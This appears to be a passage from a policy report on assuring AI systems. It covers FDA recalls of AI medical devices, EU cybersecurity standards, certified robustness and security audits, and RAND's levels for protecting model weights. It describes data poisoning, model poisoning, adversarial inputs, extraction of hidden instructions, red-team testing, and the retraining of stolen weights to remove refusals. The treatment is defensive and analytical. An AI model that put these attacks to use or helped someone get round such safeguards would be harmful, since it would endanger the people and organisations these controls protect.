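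*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this doubt seriously. Of the 903 devices in the study, manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but it was also 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for hardware, and some of the recalls they counted concerned physical or biochemical hazards that probably had little to do with AI.

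Much of the difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical device that combined software with hardware and had no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges largely overlap. Devices whose documents left unclear whether a study existed had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the uncertainty range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference). Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

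Both studies are consistent with clinical validation preventing failures, but neither can prove that it does. An association can still help FDA decide which devices to inspect first. To find out whether compulsory trials would reduce recalls, researchers would need to compare similar devices that differed only in whether FDA had required a trial. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the first study.

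Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so a company could fix a dangerous fault without appearing in the data. If doctors never find out that a device missed a clot, nobody has a reason to recall it. The Epic model would not have appeared in either study, because FDA had never authorised it.

### Faster access or stronger evidence

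Some companies want FDA to review less before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt certain software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises suspicious findings on scans. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer with one cleared product of this kind could have launched similar ones without a new 510(k). In return, it would have had to monitor their performance, tell users more about them and limit the number of sites. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that Harrison.ai argued the existing rules had created an "innovation gap" in American radiology AI.

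There is a reasonable argument for faster access. Patients also die when a useful clot detector arrives a year late, and no test on stored scans can reproduce what happens in hundreds of hospitals. If another 510(k) test would reveal little about patients, the money may be better spent on measuring results in use.

FDA refused the petition in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer is competent to develop the next device. FDA had looked at every 510(k) it cleared over several years for one type of detection software. Reviewers had put all of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies with an earlier authorisation. This suggests that FDA's review catches weaknesses that experienced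 manufacturers miss, but not how many of those weaknesses would have harmed patients.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a device stopped working properly. When software flags a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell whether the alarm is correct without a biopsy. This seriously weakens any scheme that relies on monitoring. A hospital can count alarms as they happen, but it may learn of a missed cancer only years later, if at all. FDA instead pointed manufacturers towards change control plans, which shorten the wait for updates but keep the first review.

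According to Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 recall study, wants FDA either to require studies on people before sale or to let an approval lapse if the company cannot show that its product works. An expiring approval would let patients benefit early and give the company a strong reason to finish its study. But FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had already built into their routines, which is harder than refusing it at the start.

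FDA is testing a form of early access through its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices, which lets selected manufacturers offer certain products before authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records that the agency selected the first participant in July 2026. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes the policy as letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later". Whether the policy is reckless depends largely on the quality of the data and on whether FDA stops the products that do badly.

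Generative AI will make the choice harder, because a chatbot that advises patients can receive almost any question and has no obvious predicate. As of September 2026, FDA had not authorised any device that uses it, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

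## Cybersecurity requirements for AI products

Cybersecurity requirements for AI products deal with people who try to make a system fail. Tests of clot detectors and driverless cars don't account for such people. A detector that is right about 99% of ordinary scans can do far worse against someone who looks for scans it gets wrong and submits only those. EU law has two sets of cybersecurity requirements for AI products, one for high-risk AI and one for digital products in general. A product that meets the general requirements can count as meeting the AI ones.

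### Attacks on what a model has learned

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the code, such as a missing password check, that an engineer can find and patch. AI systems have such flaws too, but an attacker can also exploit what a model has learned, and engineers cannot fix that by correcting a line of code. The usual remedy is retraining, which alters the whole model and may introduce new weaknesses.

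*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also names the AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The table explains the main ones, following the definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for these requirements, *prEN 18282* (2026).

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example for hiring software |
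|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates data that the model learns from or looks up | False records of past recruits teach it to favour one college |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a pre-trained component | The company builds on a downloaded model with a hidden bias |
| Adversarial examples (model evasion) | Crafts an input that causes a mistake | A weak application reaches the top of the list |
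| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | An outsider recovers details of past applicants |

The Act adds "model flaws" to this list without defining them. In Article 15, *robustness* covers errors and faults that arise in the system or its surroundings, while *cybersecurity* covers deliberate interference. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both accidental faults and deliberate interference can affect a model, its training data or its inputs. If the hiring software misreads a CV because of an unusual layout, the error is a cybersecurity problem if the applicant chose the layout to mislead the software, and a robustness problem otherwise. The company may be unable to tell which it is.

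These requirements protect the AI system from outsiders. Other parts of the Act, such as those on risk management, cover harm that a system causes without an attacker.

### The draft standard for AI security

Under prEN 18282, a provider first describes where and how its system will operate and what an attacker might target. It then identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, and selects measures. For each type of attack, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. For example, the hiring company might check the origin of its training records to prevent poisoning and keep an earlier version of the model to recover from an attack.

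The draft also has a clause on testing a system's resistance to poisoning, crafted inputs, leaks of confidential data and combined attacks by a "red team" (testers who play the attacker). Providers have to consider how much the attacker knows, which can change the result completely. The clause also specifies events in a system's life that trigger testing. The clause is closer to a product test than anything in EN 18286, the quality management standard.

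According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for specific pass marks. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, because defences for AI are immature. But the AI Act lets the hiring company assess itself, so the person who accepts the justification may be a colleague of the person who wrote it.

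The draft does not cover ordinary IT security, so a company could follow every clause and still lose its training data through an unpatched server. It needs other standards as well. The draft has about a page on threats specific to generative AI and more than ten on the other attacks, although some of the general measures will also apply to chatbots.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. Germany's enquiry ran until 15 July, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the text from €149.80. A catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. If the draft skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version, which CEN-CENELEC plans to start immediately after publication. Such a delay is riskier for a security standard than for most others, because attackers can read about the same issues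 in the research literature in the meantime. Even after publication, the standard will carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from smart locks to web browsers. Medical devices and motor vehicles are among the exceptions because they have their own cybersecurity rules. The Act's preamble attributes widespread vulnerabilities to weak products and inconsistent security updates from manufacturers.

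Manufacturers must assess security risks and design the product to reduce them. The product must go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it must protect its data and limit the ways attackers can get in. Manufacturers must then handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. They must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix problems without delay, generally supply security updates free of charge, and give outsiders a way to report flaws.

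The reporting duty has the shortest deadlines. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but the manufacturer has a month to send the final report.

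Reporting has been compulsory since 11 September 2026, even for products sold before that date. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools. Most manufacturers may assess their own products and pay for their own tests. Manufacturers of certain "important" products, such as browsers and password managers, may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or an equivalent. Riskier categories need an outside assessment.

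Whether the Act covers the hiring software depends on how the company delivers it. The Act covers a program or phone app that employers install, along with any cloud processing that the company provides and the software needs to work. It probably does not apply if employers only log in to a website. Larger cloud providers instead have duties under a separate EU directive on the security of networks and organisations. Many AI products reach customers only through a website, so the Act may not cover a large part of the market.

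Someone who publishes an open-source AI model without making money from it is not a manufacturer under the Act. The hiring company could build on that model, but it would then have to check a component whose training it had never seen.

The standards are late here too. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets out general principles for managing security over a product's life, and later ones will add detail for particular types of product. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, had begun the approval process for 17 of these in August. The Commission's examples of covered products include routers, operating systems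 and door locks, but no AI systems.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is also poorly suited to AI. Researchers know that neural networks in general are susceptible to crafted inputs, so a strict reading of the ban might keep most of them off the market. The Act probably avoids that result by tying its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, but how much the ban requires then depends on the manufacturer's own view of what attackers could do in practice.

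### How one law counts towards the other

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's requirements can be deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus of July 2026 repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. It does not extend to accuracy or robustness (Springlex, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024).

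The rule spares companies from proving the same thing twice, and ordinary security prevents some attacks on AI. An outsider who wants to poison the hiring company's private records usually has to break into its systems first, and access controls make this harder. Access controls do much less against a crafted CV, because the software is designed to accept CVs from strangers.

The shortcut is therefore safe only if the company's risk assessment covers AI-specific attacks as well as conventional ones such as stolen passwords. The AI Act's preamble says it should, and mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks. But a general security standard may give engineers little help in testing for either. A cautious company would apply prEN 18282 alongside the general standards, even though the shortcut might not require it.

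The AI Act normally determines who checks an AI system's cybersecurity. If the Act allows a hiring company to assess itself, the company can assess its cybersecurity too. But if an AI system is also an important or critical product under the Cyber Resilience Act, that Act's stricter procedures apply to the cybersecurity part.

### The UK code and EN 304 223

The UK government took a different route, first publishing a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification on the code, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The public enquiry on the draft standard, *prEN 304 223* (2025), ran from September to November 2025, and ETSI published the final version soon afterwards. Following EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard intended for that purpose is prEN 18282.

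EN 304 223 is also broader than the draft. It applies to AI systems whether or not the EU considers them high-risk, and it includes conventional security. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and apply to developers, system operators (such as an employer that runs the hiring software) and data custodians, who control the data. The table groups the principles by phase.

| Phase and principles | Main addressees | What an assessor can test |
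|---|---|---|
| Design: staff awareness, secure design, threat assessment, human responsibility | Developers and operators | Whether training and a threat assessment took place, but hardly whether staff would recognise an attack |
| Development: protecting assets, infrastructure and supply chain; documentation; testing | Developers and data custodians | Access controls and file integrity, fairly precisely; whether testing was "appropriate" is a judgement |
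| Deployment: communication with users and affected people | Operators and developers | Whether people received the information and whether it was accurate |
| Maintenance: updates and monitoring | Developers and operators | Patch dates and logs; a slow change in behaviour is harder to detect |
| End of life: disposal of data and models | Developers, operators and data custodians | Deletion of files, but not what other models have already learned from them |

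The best tests concern the infrastructure around the model. For example, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which an operator can use to confirm that a downloaded model is the one the developer released. The check gives a clear yes or no, but it can't detect poisoned training data, because the hash will still match.

EN 304 223 requires testing before release but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It recommends independent security testers, whom the developer or operator chooses and pays. Both the code and the standard treat a major update as a new version of the model that needs fresh security testing.

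### Certificates for a single version

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The vendor begins with a "security target", a document that defines the product under evaluation, its security functions and the threats it should withstand. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor pays, examines the design and tests the product against this document. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

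Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but does not necessarily mean that the product is more secure. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate at the fourth level for Windows 2000. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption poorly suited to a computer on the internet. The certificate covered only Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named fix, so a customer who installed the next security patch no longer had exactly the certified product.

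The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has been in use since February 2025. It is voluntary and offers two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how skilled and well-resourced an attacker the laboratory has to consider. A certificate can last up to five years. That suits a chip in a bank card, which stays much the same, but most software now needs patches far more often.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Both Microsoft and the security firm VulnCheck attribute much of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded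 flaws, though nobody knows in advance which ones they will choose. Finding a flaw is also the first step to fixing it, so the higher count does not mean that software became twice as dangerous.

Certification takes six months to a year on average, so a company that retrained its hiring software every month would release six to twelve versions before receiving its first certificate. A vendor must therefore choose between keeping the certified version, with its known flaws, and shipping a safer one that no laboratory has examined.

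EUCC partly addresses this. A certifier can extend a certificate to minor changes after a limited review, while major changes need a new evaluation. The laboratory can also assess the vendor's patching procedure in advance, which lets the vendor release some urgent fixes before anyone reviews them individually. FDA's predetermined change control plans are based on similar reasoning, though FDA also authorises numerical limits for each update. Under EUCC, as under ISO/IEC 42001, customers rely partly on the vendor's procedure instead of on tests of the version they use.

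Certification suits patching better than retraining. A patch to the login page leaves most of the program unchanged, so the laboratory's earlier results probably still hold. Retraining can change millions of numbers throughout a model, and engineers cannot identify which part stayed the same. The Cyber Resilience Act does not normally treat a security update as a substantial modification if it reduces risk without changing the product's purpose. Retraining to remove poisoned data might qualify for this exemption, yet count as a substantial modification under the AI Act if it changed how the software ranked people.

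### Certified robustness

Researchers also use "certified" to mean that a mathematical proof shows small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. They turned to proofs because testing had been unreliable. Defences against crafted inputs have generally performed poorly once testers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated all 12 recent defences they examined, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

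Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for certifying the robustness of large neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it a rigorous mathematical basis. To label an image from a car's camera, for example, the method adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label.

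Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Changing the original image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probabilities cannot change much. In the worst case they become

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ).

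Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The top label keeps its place as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for d gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change smaller than this can alter the label, even if an attacker chooses it. By contrast, Levy and Perl's certificate for emergency braking estimates how often random disturbances cause an error.

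The tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. Under the same zero-failure bound used in road testing, the network must give the same label to about 690 noisy copies without exception to establish that p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. A larger radius requires much more sampling, because raising p_A to 0.999 and lowering p_B to 0.001 increases R only to about 1.55. More noise would also enlarge the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually get worse because the image is harder to recognise.

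In 2019 the method could certify a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They used one existing model to remove the noise and another to label the cleaned image, without further training. The two models had over 800 million parameters in total, which shows that the method works with big networks. But 29% of images still had no such guarantee, even at a radius less than half that of the worked example.

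The certified radius of 1.16 is also small. It measures the straight-line distance between two images, found by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. If each value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 and moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. Most changes in a camera's view on the road, such as a new angle or a shadow across the street, also fall outside it.

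A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in 99% of the noisy copies, the formula gives the same radius and guarantees that the mistake is stable. The proof covers one image and one version of the model, so the tester must repeat the calculation for every new image and after every retraining. It also does not rule out poisoned training data or the theft of confidential data, two of the other attacks in Article 15.

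Text is harder still, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two CVs. Researchers have adapted the idea by limiting how many words an attacker may change, which gives valid proofs for tasks such as classifying short texts. But an applicant trying to mislead hiring software isn't bound by that limit and can rewrite the whole CV.

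## Security audits of AI companies and the protection of model weights

An AI product can pass every test of its resistance to attack even if someone can steal the model's weights from the developer's servers. Product cybersecurity law mainly covers what a company sells. Customers who want to know how a company protects its own systems usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both cover general business security, but a frontier model may attract far more capable thieves than a customer database.

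### Why stolen weights are a safety problem

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine most of what it can do. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without those controls, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can't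 recall them the way it can patch a flaw in a product.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Companies normally include security and choose whether to add the others. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

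Suppose a company wants to know whether its model supplier revokes former employees' access. The supplier may require managers to close accounts within a day of someone leaving. An accountant tests this control by checking the records for a sample of departures. If the supplier misses 5% of accounts and the accountant checks 25, the chance of finding no failure is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, even though an attacker needs only one open account.

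A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion and is not a certificate. The opinion can be qualified, and a Type 2 report also lists the tests and any exceptions. A buyer who asks only whether a report exists will miss these details. Suppliers usually share the full text under a confidentiality agreement, so the public rarely sees it.

ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers a company's management system for information security. The process is similar to that for ISO/IEC 42001, and under both standards the company selects its own controls. ISO/IEC 27001 provides a list of 93 to choose from.

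For both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the company pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit covers. The choice of systems matters because developers use model weights in several places, which RAND lists as training, research, internal use, public services and installations at other organisations. An audit of the public service could leave out the research computers that hold the same weights. RAND warns that strong protection in one area does not compensate for a gap in another, and a thief may need only one poorly protected copy.

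Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop. A company may include foreign intelligence services in its risk assessment, but it can also concentrate on ordinary criminals. The auditor mainly checks that the chosen controls exist and operate, which is much easier than testing whether a well-funded team could defeat them.

Both can also go out of date. A Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended, and suppliers often cover the months since then with a letter of their own stating that nothing important has changed. A developer could move its weights to a new data centre during those months without an accountant examining the site.

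### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report provides even less assurance if nobody did the testing. In March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up Delve, which sells software that prepares companies for security audits, had fabricated evidence, skipped major requirements and written conclusions for auditors who then approved them without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001.

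Delve disputes the claims. It attributed similarities between clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, as writing that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a "coordinated smear campaign". Kaushik also said the posts relied on fabricated claims and on screenshots taken out of context.

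The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve, which had been valued at $300 million. Delve later removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. The Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting quotes Kaushik's admission that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

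Delve's falling short of its standards is much less serious than the fraud that DeepDelver alleges, and the accusations remain unproven. The accountant Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considered them specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Delve's point about templates reasonably explains similar descriptions of common controls, since many start-ups use the same cloud services. It would explain identical test results less well, because an auditor should sample each client's own records.

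Whatever the truth about Delve, a buyer could hardly have learned it from one report. Comparing many reports might reveal copied text, but confidentiality agreements make such comparisons difficult. IANS warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them could face legal liability. The hiring company could therefore face claims from applicants whose data leaked, even though it had asked its supplier for the usual evidence.

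### The case for basic audits

The best argument for these audits is that many attackers rely on simple mistakes. RAND describes criminals who used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012 to attack computers from 2015 to 2018, and reportedly earned $5.9 million. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in outdated software on an employee's personal computer, which the software's maker had patched more than two years earlier. An auditor who checks update records can catch this kind of neglect, but a narrow audit could easily leave out employees' personal computers.

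Audits also give buyers some power over a supplier. A buyer can require a yearly SOC 2 report in its contract, ask about each exception the auditor reports, and leave if the supplier does not fix it. A supplier that lies to its auditor or customers also takes a legal risk that it would avoid by saying nothing about its security.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides some evidence on whether organisations with basic security certificates suffer fewer losses. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor reviews. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. Organisations renew either certificate every year.

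The UK government has reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure does not show how many claims certification prevents, because careful organisations are more likely to apply. For example, suppose that each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim, and that the certificate has no effect. If 95% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the claim rates will be 1.45% and 8.2%, so certified firms will make 82% fewer claims.

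For this sorting to explain the whole 92%, careless firms would have to make at least 12.5 times as many claims as careful ones. A gap this large suggests that the controls may do some good, but differences in size and type of business could widen it. The scheme includes free insurance for many small UK organisations, and a five-person firm may rarely suffer a loss worth claiming for. Some may forget they have the insurance.

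Researchers could better measure whether certification reduces losses by offering it free to a random selection of firms and comparing their later losses with those of other firms. Even a large benefit would mostly come from preventing common attacks, because the five controls are not designed to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security levels on what attackers can do rather than on a general list of good practices. Its researchers identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

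| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying weights difficult |
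| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes model weights slower to steal, since they can run to terabytes. Over a connection carrying a billion bits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps the connection at 10 million bits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the cap because an intruder who controls the network software could raise a cap set there. The experts disagreed about this measure, and some thought it would be ineffective and seriously hinder legitimate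 use.

Testing also becomes harder at each level. At SL3, the developer hires an elite outside team, gives it access to designs and code, and has it test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers also try to extract the weights. If they fail, the developer learns that those testers could not do it with the methods they tried, but a state may have tools that nobody else knows about. The zero-failure calculation for driverless cars is little help here, because attackers choose their methods and can keep trying until one works.

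The estimates of which measures would stop which attackers are based on the judgement of 32 experts, not on measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Better data will be hard to obtain. National security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that a developer is secure.

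Securing model weights still leaves a developer's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five security levels to techniques for building better models. A spy could learn such a technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on outgoing data offer little protection. The paper recommends dividing knowledge among staff so that few people know a complete method, but at the higher levels this would greatly restrict how researchers work.

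### How secure the leading developers are

Developers' public statements and outsiders' estimates put the developers' security well below SL5. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that it had implemented SL2 security. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found this claim credible, although the company had not justified it. It considered SL2 too weak for the models of the time. OpenAI had not said which attackers it could stop, and the author guessed that its security was slightly above SL2.

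Anthropic uses its own scale, and its ASL-3 standard has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers ASL-3 covers. The excluded group includes staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objects that many outsiders can hack an employee, so the exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders.

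The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026 but gave no evidence for the estimate. It noted that Anthropic had some measures close to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data, although network software rather than hardware enforced the data limit. It also described Anthropic's recent lapses as signs of a low baseline. The company had accidentally exposed source code for its Claude Code product, and a configuration error had revealed information about an unreleased model.

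In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and that nobody obtained the weights. Revoking the key ended the contractors' access, but it would not have stopped a thief who had the weights from using the model. Anthropic already listed SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 among its credentials, which evidently did not rule out such lapses.

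According to the same account, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people for access. It acknowledges that its protections are not designed to stop states with new methods of attack, and says no frontier developer meets that standard. The admission is useful, but outsiders cannot judge the controls properly because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

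Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The company does not promise to reach SL4 alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the reasoning is that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind less careful rivals.

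That argument is strongest when a thief could steal an equally capable model elsewhere. If one company has a clear lead, its own security can keep the most dangerous model out of a thief's hands whatever its rivals do. Cost is another obstacle, and so is feasibility. In its May security goals, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

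### A scale without a certificate

No law or formal standard appears to have made RAND's levels compulsory, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, but they do not have to meet a RAND level. Researchers have begun to draft a standard for SL5, starting with matters that take years to plan, such as building data centres.

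RAND's security levels (SLs) have had more influence on companies' voluntary policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch. No certifier issues an SL3 certificate, so a company that claims SL3 is assessing itself. RAND intended its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, so two companies could adopt different measures and both claim the same level in good faith.

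A formal scheme would also have to keep some findings confidential, because a public explanation of exactly why a developer falls short of SL4 could help someone steal its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes confidential outside audits that cover information security along with other risks and state how much confidence each conclusion deserves. Anthropic's policy also favours having third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, preferably for all frontier developers at once.

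## US state laws on independent audits of frontier AI developers

Four US states passed laws in 2026 on who may check AI systems and their developers. Only Illinois makes such checks mandatory, requiring the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California will set rules for auditors, Connecticut will run a trial with up to five auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study. None of these states has decided how safe a model must be.

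### Regulatory markets

The laws resemble parts of a scheme that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to voters. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses its targets.

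Competition could reward leniency, as with other assessors whom clients choose, and the scheme relies on the government detecting that leniency from the results. This is realistic for car crashes, which are common enough to count, but much harder for catastrophes, because years may pass without one even if the private regulators are ineffective.

### What the states enacted

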